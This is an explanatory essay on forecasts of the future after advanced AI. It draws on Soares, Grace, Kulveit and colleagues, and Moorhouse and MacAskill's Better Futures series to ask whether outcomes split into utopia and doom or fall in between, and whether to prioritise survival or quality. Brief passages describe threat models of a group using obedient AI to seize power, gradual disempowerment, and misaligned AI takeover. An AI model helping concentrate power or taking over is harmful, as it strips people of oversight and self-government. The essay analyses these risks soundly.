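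Aligned superintelligence could help with some of these decisions, but some would come before it existed. Others need agreement in advance, because countries and companies might agree to share power while none of them knows who will have the most powerful AI, but refuse once that is clear. The decisions the paper lists include those about new weapons, the rights of digital minds, claims on resources in space, and the effect of AI on people's ability to work out what is true.

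The paper makes a strong case that alignment isn't the only thing that matters, but it doesn't by itself show that outcomes will be moderate. A forecaster who expects either a very good or a very bad future could reply that the decisions beyond alignment only determine which one humanity gets, since an engineered plague could be as final as a misaligned AI. In-between worlds result if people handle some of these decisions well and others badly. Suppose, for illustration, that four such decisions remain after alignment, each with an independent 70% chance of going well. All four go well in 24% of cases, all four go badly in about 1%, and the other 75% are mixtures. In one mixture, people might cure most diseases and share power widely while treating conscious AI systems as property. If the decisions are as hard to reverse as the paper predicts, that could last a very long time.

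The most worrying of these possibilities is that a small group controls the AI. A company or government might build a system that reliably follows its owners' instructions, and use it to pull ahead of everyone else in research, weapons and money. Until now, even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to cooperate. An owner whose AI could do all those jobs would need far fewer people's cooperation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls this human takeover, and recommends making it harder by spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries.

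Living conditions would depend on the rulers. Some might terrorise their subjects, while others might leave everyone comfortable but make all the important decisions. Either arrangement could last unusually long, because obedient machines don't rebel or age, and medical advances might keep the rulers alive too.

A two-peaked forecaster might hope that such rulers would eventually turn out generous, and could draw on a comment on Soares's essay. The commenter, who was explaining coherent extrapolated volition, wrote only about their own wishes. They predicted that extrapolating those wishes would give the same final answer as extrapolating everyone's, partly because they would want everyone else's to count. They also thought the universe so rich in resources that they would satisfy their own selfish desires almost immediately, leaving the rest for the welfare of others. This reasoning has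 some force for a ruler who sincerely asks the AI what a wiser version of themselves would want, but nothing obliges a ruler to ask. Some desires also persist when resources are plentiful, such as the desire to humiliate rivals or impose one religion everywhere.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Humans could also lose control without any machine trying to seize it or any group setting out to rule. Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this gradual disempowerment in a 2025 paper. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. AI that can replace people in these roles removes much of that need.

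Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that could look sensible at each step. Firms that use AI outcompete firms that employ people, so owners switch even if they would prefer not to. As wages supply a smaller share of tax revenue, governments depend less on the citizens who earn them. AI produces more of what people read and watch, and much of it spreads because it holds attention rather than because it benefits anyone. These changes reinforce each other, since companies that profit from automation can pay for political influence, and a government that depends on those companies has less reason to restrain them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that human influence could eventually shrink past the point of recovery, possibly ending in catastrophe for humanity, even if no AI system ever suddenly seized power.

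Much of this process falls between the extremes. In its early decades, people might be richer than ever and vote in elections that matter a little less each time. *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* distinguishes being mostly in power from being absolutely in power. A democratic government is mostly in power in its own country, and even North Korea's government falls well short of absolute control. An AI-run society could be anywhere along that range, so a forecast that AI will be "in power" leaves open how much freedom people would keep.

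Researchers disagree about whether the middle of the process would last. Kulveit and colleagues see a slide that becomes harder to stop as it continues, so it would lead slowly to a very bad outcome. A more hopeful two-peaked forecaster can reply that this is a problem only for poorly aligned AI. Soares thinks a truly aligned superintelligence might set up guardrails and then hand many choices about the future back to humanity. An ideal system might do this, but companies trying to win customers have little reason to build one that returns power to people who didn't pay for it. An AI that does exactly what each customer asks could still help produce a world that none of them would have chosen.

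### AI that disappoints

The simplest way to get a middling future is for AI to turn out less powerful than its promoters claim. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025), a chapter for a book on AI ethics, questions claims that superintelligence is near and will solve humanity's largest problems. Some people argue that we should accept worse climate change for now to build the technology that will fix it. The chapter concludes that we don't have enough reason to think a superintelligence able to do that is close.

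If so, the next few decades might bring better software, a lot of disruption at work, and roughly the same wars and diseases as before. AI doesn't need to be superhuman to help a police state watch its citizens or a criminal design a virus, so such worlds could be troubled as well as ordinary. The chapter's doubt about timing doesn't settle whether they would last. If superintelligence arrives in 2090 instead of 2035, the in-between period is longer, but it is still unclear whether such worlds could continue afterward.

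The result would last only if the limit were permanent, and two-peaked forecasters generally don't expect that. Soares thinks it so unlikely that humanity would go forever without superintelligence that, if he saw it happen, he would suspect a permanent dictatorship opposed to the technology. Even if people somehow managed without it and no aliens interfered, he gives a strong or weak utopia a combined 82% chance. He expects humans to do much of what a superintelligence would have done, but "the long way", over an immense time. This depends on people being free to leave failing societies and start new ones elsewhere in space. Without that freedom, he sees a large chance that humanity gets stuck in something much worse. He therefore replies to the sceptics that an ordinary century is weak evidence about the very long run, in which he expects middling outcomes to become rare even without AI.

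### Life going off the rails

In the post that prompted the argument about spare capacity, Grace guessed that there was maybe a 10–20% chance of AI causing human extinction in the coming decades. She was more distressed than that probability alone would explain, because she found it hard to imagine life not "going kind of off the rails" even without extinction. She expected to lose things like writing, explaining things to people, taking pride in skills, and friendships in which people can be of use to one another. She didn't trust that the replacements would be good, or that anyone could reverse the change.

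She gave no probability for this, so she didn't say how the other 80–90% divides. But her statement shows that someone can give a fairly low estimate of extinction and still find little comfort in the other outcomes. Unlike the others in this section, the world she fears doesn't require anyone to be oppressed or poor. A machine that can do everything better than people may be enough to cause it.

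Several readers thought she was mistaking change for loss. One suggested replacing "AI" with "industrial revolution" in her post, noting that most people would rather live now than in the Middle Ages. Another answered that what matters is what happens to people who fail to adapt. Ignoring a new social network does little harm, but some peasants lost their land to factory builders and starved. Others expected people to invent games and contests that would give their lives meaning, as they already do with sport. One said that a world like a vast theme park would be better than the present, with its sorrows, but doubted it would preserve the sense of purpose that comes from scarcity. Another commenter thought that a future in which AI gradually made every human skill worthless would be worse in many ways than dying suddenly.

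The distress might fade as new generations grow up knowing nothing else, or it might persist because there is no longer any pressure to change. Readers also proposed ways to avoid it, such as letting communities adopt the technology at different speeds while AI protects the slower ones from the faster. But people might cheat by secretly asking for a little extra intelligence, which would give everyone else a reason to do the same.

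People who expect outcomes to fall at one of two extremes reply that an AI that truly understood what people valued would protect it, including the effort they put into things. The commenter who saw nothing stable between utopia and death argued that an aligned AI could preserve much of what matters now and remove only the suffering and scarcity that people hadn't chosen. One reader had heard this answer many times and was still unconvinced. This reader loved learning because it meant exploring something new, and that would feel corrupted if a machine already had the answer and could make every step easier. Even if an AI agreed to keep its discoveries to itself, the reader would still know it had made them.

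## How the yardstick decides what counts as a good future

Nobody would be poor or oppressed in the future that Grace feared, so it would be a success by ordinary measures. Someone who compared it with the best future humanity could have had might still call it a terrible waste. Two forecasters who agree about every event of the next thousand years can divide the remaining probability differently if they use different yardsticks.

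Some people judge a world by whether its inhabitants are healthy, prosperous, safe and free. Others compare it with the best world humanity could realistically have reached, which may include billions of settled galaxies. Soares's categories use the second yardstick.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) defend the more demanding yardstick in detail. They argue that even a rich, free and happy civilisation could achieve only a small part of what was possible.

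### From extinction to the best feasible future

Moorhouse and MacAskill give extinction a value of 0 and a "best feasible future" a value of 1. The best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile of the ways things could go, so only one in ten thousand would be better. A near-best future, or eutopia, has a value of at least 0.9, and a "mostly-great" future has a value of at least 0.5.

The values in between come from comparing the certainty of a particular future with a lottery whose only outcomes are the best feasible future and near-term extinction. If the two seem equally good when the lottery has a 30% chance of the best future, the particular future is worth 30%. Preferring the lottery doesn't commit anyone to entering it, since it may be wrong to take such risks with other people's lives.

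This definition makes Moorhouse and MacAskill's conclusion harder to accept than it first sounds. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and artificial minds suffer very little. On a human scale, it would be hard to improve. If this utopia is worth less than half of the best feasible future, we should prefer a coin toss between that future and everyone's death to having the utopia for certain. Most people would surely disagree. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious, so they need arguments strong enough to overturn that reaction.

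### How a pleasant world could lose most of its value

Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment, and that often even the victims did not see that these things were wrong. They think the present is no exception. Tens of billions of farm animals live in misery every year, which they think may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. People with other moral views see different catastrophes. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, many religious people think most of humanity follows the wrong faith, and socialists point to extreme inequality.

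These judgments can't all be right, and moralists may exaggerate, but the history supports the more modest claim that serious failings can be hard to see from inside a society and that wealth doesn't remove all of them.

A rich and contented society could also go wrong on questions that hardly matter today, such as how many people there should be. Under total utilitarianism, a small population of very happy people might miss almost all the value that a vast one could have had. Nobody in the small society would notice the loss, because the missing people would never have existed. On a critical-level view, which counts a life as negative if its total wellbeing falls below some threshold, a vast population of happy but very short lives could be worse than nobody at all.

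Digital minds raise a similar problem. If people own them as they own software today, the result could be slavery on an enormous scale. If digital minds can vote, they could soon outnumber human voters and control society, which would be a disaster if human values matter in a special way. People also disagree about whether only conscious experience makes a life go well or whether knowledge, friendship and achievement matter too. Today both groups favour better health and less poverty. But a society that can design minds might have to choose between machines in permanent bliss and people with rich, difficult lives, and each group would think the other's choice would lose nearly all the future's possible value.

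Moorhouse and MacAskill don't say which answers are right. They argue that society often has no safe option that would be great on most reasonable moral views. They also think we tend to underestimate how far we are from a near-best future, because people who get what they want soon adjust to it and notice what is still missing. MacAskill has compared this with medieval stories of Cockaigne, a land of endless food where nobody grew old. A peasant might have taken today's rich countries for Cockaigne, but their residents can see plenty to improve.

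### Multiplying the parts

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating a future's value as the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored from 0 to 1. One mistake could then spoil an otherwise very good future, because a low score on any factor lowers the whole product.

| Scores on five factors | Average score | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on all five | 0.5 | 3% |
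| 0.9 on all five | 0.9 | 59% |
| 0.98 on all five | 0.98 | 90% |
| 1 on four, 0.1 on the other | 0.82 | 10% |

A society that scored 90% on every factor would be mostly-great but well short of near-best. One that was perfect on four factors but failed badly on the fifth would lose nine-tenths of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to a person who has good health, close friends and plenty of money but suffers from severe depression. That person's life may be much closer to an average one than to the best lives today.

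They also draw each of the five scores at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The average future is worth about 0.03, three-quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034, and one in a thousand is worth more than about 0.48. They define the best feasible future as the one at the 99.99th percentile, which is worth about 0.64. Only about 0.6% of the random futures are worth at least half that.

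These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Averaging the factors instead of multiplying them would give the society with one bad failure 82%, not 10%. The factors also may not be independent, because a society wise enough to treat digital minds well might also be wise about other questions. If all five scores were always equal, the average future would be worth 17% of the best, and 13% of futures would be mostly-great. With ten independent factors, the average falls to 0.1%, and one reader observed that with hundreds it would be almost too small to write down. The model shows how a single flaw could remove most of a future's value, but we can't learn from it whether real flaws work that way.

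### Theories that are hard or easy to satisfy

Moorhouse and MacAskill classify theories of value by what share of surviving futures would be mostly-great if nobody tried any harder than today to bring about the best outcome. They call a theory "fussy" if very few would be, perhaps fewer than 1%, and "easygoing" if many would be.

The clearest fussy theories are those, like total utilitarianism, on which value grows in proportion to resources. Humanity could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect the best uses of matter and energy to be far better than almost all others, so a near-best future would need most of those galaxies to be put to very nearly the best use. Their evidence includes a survey in which over half the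 respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, though this is weak evidence about minds that nobody has built.

Such theories also imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is vastly better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia confined to our solar system, a conclusion many people find absurd.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most theories on which value levels off are fussy too, even though a solar system of happy people might seem to achieve most of the possible value on such theories. Suppose there is a ceiling on the value of the whole universe. If the universe is enormous and contains many other civilisations, humanity adds only a little to the total, and a small piece of a curve is almost a straight line. In practice, value would again grow in proportion to humanity's resources.

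The ceiling might instead apply only to what humanity adds. The result then depends on how the theory combines good and bad things. Suppose a score starts at 0, each unit of good moves it halfway to a ceiling of 1, and each unit of bad moves it halfway to a floor of −1. Society A produces ten units of good and one of bad, while society B produces five units of good and none of bad. Subtracting the bad from the good before scoring gives A 0.998 and B 0.97. Scoring the two separately and adding the results gives A about 0.5 and B still 0.97.

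Under separate scoring, even a trace of suffering greatly lowers a future's value. A splendid civilisation might spread around all 10²² stars within reach and devote one part in 10²² of its resources, or one star system's worth, to bad things. If one star system of good things is enough for a mostly-great future, the same amount of bad things is enough to prevent one. One part in 10²² of the world's $400 trillion of wealth would be about four millionths of a cent.

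Subtracting the bad from the good first produces an easygoing theory, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible. On this theory, millions of galaxies of misery, exactly balanced by enough galaxies of joy, would be worth no more than extinction, yet adding one star system of common-sense utopia would make the whole future mostly-great. If there is no limit on how bad things can get, the theory may also favour extinction, because a small chance of a terrible future could outweigh a large chance of an excellent one.

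They conclude that most plausible theories are fussy. The argument works by elimination and covers only theories that can rank every pair of prospects and assign numbers to them. Someone who dislikes every option might reasonably blame the attempt to score whole futures numerically. In *Better Futures*, the series that contains the essay, MacAskill (2025) says he worries about being led astray by such abstract arguments and is not recommending that people abandon common sense.

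### When nobody knows which theory is right

Most people who think about these theories are unsure which to accept. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who gives equal weight to three of them.

| Future | Value has no limits | Value has an upper and a lower limit | Value has an upper limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
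| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The simplest approach is to average across each row, which gives the common-sense utopia about 0.53, just enough to count as mostly-great. But averaging assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three theories, and Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this assumption. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Anyone using this method would have had to respond by giving the theory without limits less than a billionth of its former weight in familiar choices. It would be strange for a theory on which size matters to lose influence because the universe turned out to be bigger.

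They prefer two other methods. One puts the theories on a common scale based on how widely each theory's values for possible futures vary. The other looks for outcomes on which pairs of theories seem to agree. Both give the theory without limits more influence over choices between futures better than extinction, so even a person who is unsure about which theory is right ends up fairly hard to satisfy.

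The method used to combine theories of value can reverse a decision. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious option and a bold one. The cautious option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, 5% of eutopia and 5% of extinction. The bold option has a 70% chance of eutopia, 20% of extinction and 10% of dystopia. Simple averaging strongly favours the cautious option, because one theory counts the worst future as 10,000 times as bad as the best is good. Scaling each theory by the spread of its values makes the options nearly equal, with the cautious one slightly ahead. Comparing the theories in pairs makes the bold option look far better. Moorhouse and MacAskill draw no firm conclusion about which method is right.

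### Whether agreement or bargaining would get there anyway

People can be likely to hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. The companion essay, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), considers whether people might aim at a near-best future in the same way.

Everyone might come to agree on what is best and want to bring it about. People already agree that health and wealth are good, but the essay points out that both are useful for almost any purpose. Agreement is likely to weaken once technology lets people pursue their final goals directly, just as two people walking in different directions from the same spot are close after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Past moral progress is also weak evidence of future agreement, since industrial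 economies may have favoured today's values for reasons that won't apply once AI does the work.

Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but according to the essay, many people would probably reject conclusions they find alien or prefer advisers who share their assumptions. If there are objective moral truths, the right view may be too strange to motivate most people. If there are none, people who start with different moral views have little reason to reach exactly the same one. Even two convinced utilitarians could disagree about which of countless possible experiences were best.

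Greater wealth might make people more generous once they have satisfied their own wants. Giving by today's billionaires is limited evidence for this. They hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return.

Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about bargaining. If most people want a common-sense utopia and a small group wants to maximise total wellbeing across the universe, the majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. AI might help find and enforce such deals. Bargaining works less well between groups that each want as many resources as possible for incompatible purposes, such as the worship of different gods.

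Bargaining also allows threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless he gives her resources. If she carries out the threat, the world may be worse than if the two had never met. Forethought reaches the following verdicts on whether bargaining would produce a mostly-great future.

| Theory of value | Some threats carried out | No threats carried out |
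|---|---|---|
| Levels off; bad subtracted from good; bad things have modest weight | likely | likely |
| Levels off; bad subtracted from good; bad things weigh heavily | unlikely | likely |
| Levels off; good and bad scored separately | unlikely | likely |
| Keeps growing; bad things have modest weight | uncertain, probably unlikely | unlikely |
| Keeps growing; bad things weigh heavily | unlikely | unlikely |

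All of this depends on some people with power holding the right view and caring enough to act on it. One reader of the series thought that combination unlikely. A dictatorship or an early, irreversible decision could also prevent bargaining.

These arguments made MacAskill somewhat more optimistic. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he estimated that the future, given survival, would have less than 1% of the value it could have. He later moved closer to 10%, and then to between 5% and 10%. If no surviving future is worth less than nothing, an average of 10% means that at most about 11% of surviving futures are near-best and at most 20% are mostly-great.

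Ord's guesses imply a 60% chance of a splendid future, which is far more hopeful than MacAskill's view. Some of the gap may reflect different expectations about what people will do, and some may come from Ord's vaguer yardstick.

### Objections to the scale

A scale from 0 to 1 leaves out futures worse than extinction. One reader objected that the product model also omits them, even though people could spread suffering wildlife through space, neglect digital minds or punish wrongdoers excessively. Allowing negative scores would break the model, because multiplying two negative factors gives a positive result.

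Leaving these futures out can make a negative value look positive. If nine in ten surviving futures are worth 10% of the best one, and the tenth is as bad as the best is good, the average value given survival is −1%. Counting the terrible future as zero would raise it to +9%.

Tremlett (2026), in *Better Futures Highlight Week*, invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to question Moorhouse, and one of them raised this problem. Moorhouse replied in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they considered them very unlikely or unimportant. MacAskill estimates in draft work that bad things deserve roughly four to ten times the weight of good ones, but he expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones. That expectation matters a great deal, because at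 a weight of ten, a civilisation that spent one-eleventh of its resources on bad things and the rest on good ones would have no net value.

The scale is also a poor guide to whether the people in a future would be glad to be alive. A future worth 0.001% of the best sounds barren, but it might contain billions of people with long and happy lives. Moorhouse partly conceded this in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, where he described a "missing mood" in the way the essays measure value and said that the joy, freedom and discovery in a world that scores close to zero would be "entirely real". He still thinks the fraction is useful for comparing futures.

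Other people reject the yardstick because they care mainly about people alive now, so they don't see empty galaxies as a waste. To them, a world that gave the present population long, healthy and free lives might be near-best, and extinction would be terrible chiefly because it would kill those people. MacAskill accepts that we may have special obligations to people in the present, and that these generally favour preventing catastrophe. He says the series covers only one part of morality, the long-term consequences. That limit is fair, but someone who puts most weight on those obligations has little reason to divide the remaining probability his way.

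Another reader of the thread agreed that the target is narrow but questioned whether aiming at it is useful. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare humanity to a crew sailing to a small island. The reader preferred to think of society as a ship drifting through better and worse waters, and wanted to improve the ship because the essays suggest it will probably miss the island. MacAskill's goal is closer to the reader's view than the island comparison implies. He calls it "viatopia", a state in which catastrophe is unlikely, many options remain open, and society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes without yet knowing what they are.

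### P(utopia) instead of p(doom)

A separate post on the Effective Altruism Forum applies an extreme version of the demanding yardstick and argues that the probability of utopia matters far more than p(doom). It assumes total utilitarianism and sorts futures with superintelligence into three kinds. In the first, the AI is misaligned. In the second, called "mediocre", it serves ordinary human values, and ten billion happy people live around every star in the reachable galaxies. In the third, utopia, it uses all available energy to produce as much wellbeing as possible, which the post estimates would be about 10¹⁵ times as much as in the mediocre future.

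Given that ratio, cutting p(doom) from 20% to 10% would add almost no value if all ten points went to mediocre worlds, while moving even one point from mediocre worlds to utopia would add far more. A different yardstick can reverse this ranking. If the mediocre future were worth 80% of the best, as the common-sense utopia is in two of the three theories above, moving ten points from doom to mediocre worlds would gain 8% of the best possible value, while moving ten points from mediocre worlds to utopia would gain only 2%.

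One critic thought that a superintelligence serving normal human values would be "a big win", and that many people would find a universe of blissful brains without love, friendship or challenges undesirable. The critic compared working to impose one's own values instead of preventing extinction to defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, because if every group did it, everyone might end up extinct. The critic also thought ten billion people per star was far too low, since forecasters already expect Earth alone to support more. This is fair, but even a thousand times as many people would leave a gap of 10¹².

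A stronger objection was that an AI might divide its resources between several sets of values, giving half the universe to utilitarian ends and a few planets to people with more modest wishes. The result would be about half as good as utopia by utilitarian standards. The person who made the original argument agreed that this showed the framework was wrong, and proposed looking instead at how much influence utilitarian values would have over the AI. Another participant still doubted that such compromises were likely, because a single AI or group might control nearly everything without needing to bargain. The dispute therefore depends on the same question about bargaining that Moorhouse and MacAskill raise.

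### The same worlds under two yardsticks

The table uses invented probabilities for a forecaster who gives 10% to existential catastrophe and spreads the other 90% over six kinds of world. The human-scale column rates each world by how healthy, prosperous, safe and free its people are. The other column compares each world with the best feasible future, assuming that value keeps growing with resources and that digital minds count as much as people.

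| Surviving world | Probability | Human scale | Against the best feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, healthy people settle the reachable universe and use nearly all of it in the best way | 5% | flourishing | flourishing |
| Common-sense utopia within the solar system | 30% | flourishing | mediocre |
| People are rich and free, and own vast numbers of suffering digital workers | 10% | flourishing | troubled |
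| Everyone lives roughly as people in rich democracies do today | 20% | mediocre | mediocre |
| People are comfortable, but AI-run institutions leave them few real decisions | 10% | mediocre | mediocre |
| Repression, wars and engineered plagues continue | 15% | troubled | troubled |

On the human scale, 50% of the remainder is flourishing, about 33% is mediocre and about 17% is troubled. Measured against the best feasible future, about 6% of the remainder is flourishing, 67% is mediocre and 28% is troubled. The forecaster's predictions are the same in both cases, including a p(doom) of 10%.

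Even that 10% holds only if the smaller worlds can still grow. If the common-sense utopia could never expand beyond the solar system, someone using the more demanding yardstick would have to count it as an existential catastrophe. P(doom) would then rise from 10% to 40%, and three-quarters of that would come from a world of a hundred billion very happy people.

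## Mistakes in deciding what to work on

The choice of what to work on depends on how good the future would be if catastrophe is avoided. People who assume it would be near-utopian will conclude that they can improve the future only by making catastrophe less likely. But if most worlds that avoid catastrophe would fall far short of that, people can also work on making those worlds better, which might do more good. Hardly anyone who gives a p(doom) also forecasts how good those worlds would be.

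### The chance of survival times its value

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) treats the expected value of the future as the product of two numbers. The first is the probability that humanity reaches 2100 without anything locking it into a future worth almost nothing. The second is the value of the future given survival, on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1.

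In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) works through an example with an 80% chance of survival and a value given survival of 10% of the best possible, figures he says are close to his own views. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. Removing all risk of catastrophe, and changing nothing else, would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving world as good as possible, with the risk unchanged, would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising value given survival from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

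The ratio falls quickly as p(doom) rises and depends heavily on value given survival. The table shows the gains for MacAskill's 10%, then the ratio for 10% and two higher figures.

| P(doom) | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect quality | Ratio if surviving worlds are worth 10% | Ratio if worth 50% | Ratio if worth 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 81 | 9 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 | 4 | 0.4 |
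| 50% | 0.05 | 0.45 | 9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

A p(doom) alone isn't enough to decide between preventing catastrophe and improving the worlds that survive. The two gains are equal when the chance of survival equals the value of surviving worlds as a share of the best. For someone who gives doom 20% and thinks surviving worlds are worth 90% of the best, preventing catastrophe would gain more than twice as much as improving those worlds. For someone with the same p(doom) who shares MacAskill's view of surviving worlds, improving them would gain 36 times as much as preventing catastrophe.

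These ratios compare solving each problem completely, which nobody can do. With MacAskill's numbers, adding one percentage point to the value of the future given survival does 8 times as much good as adding one point to the chance of survival. Forethought prefers to compare cutting each problem by the same proportion, which again gives a ratio of 36.

Putting someone's published p(doom) into the formula can also be a mistake, because Forethought defines catastrophe unusually narrowly. It counts a future as worth almost nothing only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, so an AI takeover that left behind something worth 2% of the best future would count as survival.

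The multiplication also treats the two numbers as independent, and they may not be. In Forethought's example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. The averages are still 20% and 10%. But if someone's work prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run. That makes the average value of a rescued future 1.9%, so removing all the risk would gain about 0.004 instead of 0.02.

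In the discussion under MacAskill's post *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, one reader doubted this link between danger and a poor future. Competition between companies and countries makes AI more dangerous, the reader argued, but it has also driven much of human progress, so a world that narrowly avoided disaster might go on to do very well. Another pointed out that much of the danger depends on how hard alignment is technically, which has little to do with how well people govern themselves. MacAskill answered that in a well-run world someone else would probably have prevented the catastrophe already. He also called his argument "a bit of a throwaway", and the fivefold reduction comes from numbers that Forethought chose for illustration.

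### Bostrom's rule

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for focusing on survival long before p(doom) became a common term. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he wrote that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians who add up everyone's wellbeing and are neutral about risk. He later proposed that, as a rule of thumb, anyone trying to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He called this rule maxipok.

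Bostrom wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if they vary continuously between the two. So the case for maxipok depends on a forecast that puts most of the probability near those two extremes.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against both the rule and the forecast. It splits the effect of any action into two parts:

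- the change in the chance of survival, multiplied by the old value given survival;
- the change in value given survival, multiplied by the new chance of survival.

Maxipok considers only the chance of survival, and the paper gives an example in which this does harm. In the example, terrorists have gained weapons that could kill everyone, and governments can form a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also make the world permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, reducing the value of the future by 5%. Maxipok recommends the world government even though it would lower the expected value of the future by about 4%. Given the 5% loss, forming it would be worthwhile only if it removed a risk above 5%.

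A defender of maxipok could say that real choices rarely look like this, because surviving futures all end up about equally good. Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best course. A civilisation would then either reach that course or miss it, much as an object passing a planet either falls in or escapes. Forethought's counterexample is an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it so as not to change his mind.

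Wealth might not lead people to converge either, because some wants are never satisfied. A person might want to collect as many galaxies as possible. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth can satisfy them all.

Another defence of the two-peaked forecast is that the best use of matter and energy may be more than a thousand times better than nearly all others. A civilisation would then either choose that use or end up with a future worth almost nothing by comparison. Forethought finds the evidence mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, which suggests that the best experiences are far better than ordinary ones. But people's sense of light, sound and weight grows much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may work the same way.

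Even if the best use is that much better, several groups might divide up the universe and use their shares differently. If one group uses a tenth of the galaxies in the best way and the others waste theirs, the future is worth about 10% of the best possible future. The value could fall anywhere between the extremes, and small changes in each group's share would matter. In MacAskill's example, raising the better group's share from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk of catastrophe. This is the paper's most convincing argument, but it assumes that no single group or AI system takes everything. Someone who expects one superintelligence to overpower all its rivals has little reason to accept it.

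### When survival is unlikely

A forecaster who puts p(doom) at 99% could in theory still favour work on the quality of surviving worlds. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 100% would multiply the expected value of the future by 100. Improving surviving worlds could do as much good only if they are now worth 1% or less of the best future, and some theories of value imply that they are.

MacAskill wrote that the argument "doesn't go through" for people with a very high p(doom). In 2026 another writer accepted the arithmetic for such people but still advised them to focus on survival, even if the best futures were hundreds of times better than the mediocre ones.

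The chance that humanity survives affects what the surviving worlds look like. If survival is likely, most of those worlds continue present trends, and people can plan for them using what they know now. If survival is unlikely, something strange must have happened in the worlds where humanity did survive. Perhaps a group used AI to seize power, terrorists destroyed the data centres, or civilisation collapsed and most knowledge was lost. It is hard to work out today what would help in such a world.

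The same action could also help in one strange world and harm in another. Suppose someone works to shift power from AI companies to governments. If humanity survives because governments responded wisely to early accidents, the work was probably useful. If it survives because governments started a nuclear war over something trivial and the war halted AI, the work may have made the future worse. The event that saves humanity might also undo what someone worked on. For example, a law on digital minds won't last long if a coup abolishes the legislature.

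The argument is weaker if survival depends on one lucky detail, such as the random starting values of a single training run, because the surviving worlds would otherwise look ordinary. It also matters less at a p(doom) of 20%, where most worlds survive without any unusual event. For pessimists, though, it makes work on quality less attractive than the table suggests. At 90%, the gains from perfect survival and perfect quality are equal, but the surviving worlds, where work on quality would help, are hard to plan for.

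### How hard it is to improve surviving worlds

The 36-to-1 ratio compares the sizes of the two problems but leaves out how much good a year's work on either one would do. MacAskill says the strongest argument against his view is that improving surviving worlds may be much harder than preventing catastrophe, and he wrote in his forum post that "if the argument falls down, it falls down here". That is why he claims only that the two are "in the same ballpark" and isn't confident that improving surviving worlds should come first.

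Forethought guesses that work on quality is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival, but that the same effort achieves 10 to 100 times less, so it concludes that the two factors roughly cancel out. At the extremes of both ranges, the ratio of 36 could fall to 3.6 or rise to 360. If work on quality were a thousand times less tractable and only ten times more neglected, the ratio would fall to 0.36, and work on survival would be the better choice. The paper calls its figure for neglectedness a rough guess and says tractability is the least certain of its estimates, so a ratio of 36 isn't enough to decide which to work on.

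The case that the quality of the future is more neglected than survival depends on how much people want to stay alive. The United States government values preventing one death at about $10 million, which implies that Americans would together pay more than $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of everyone in the country dying. Once people believe the danger is real, some of that money should follow, along with political will. Few people feel as strongly about whether someone thousands of years from now makes a subtle moral mistake.

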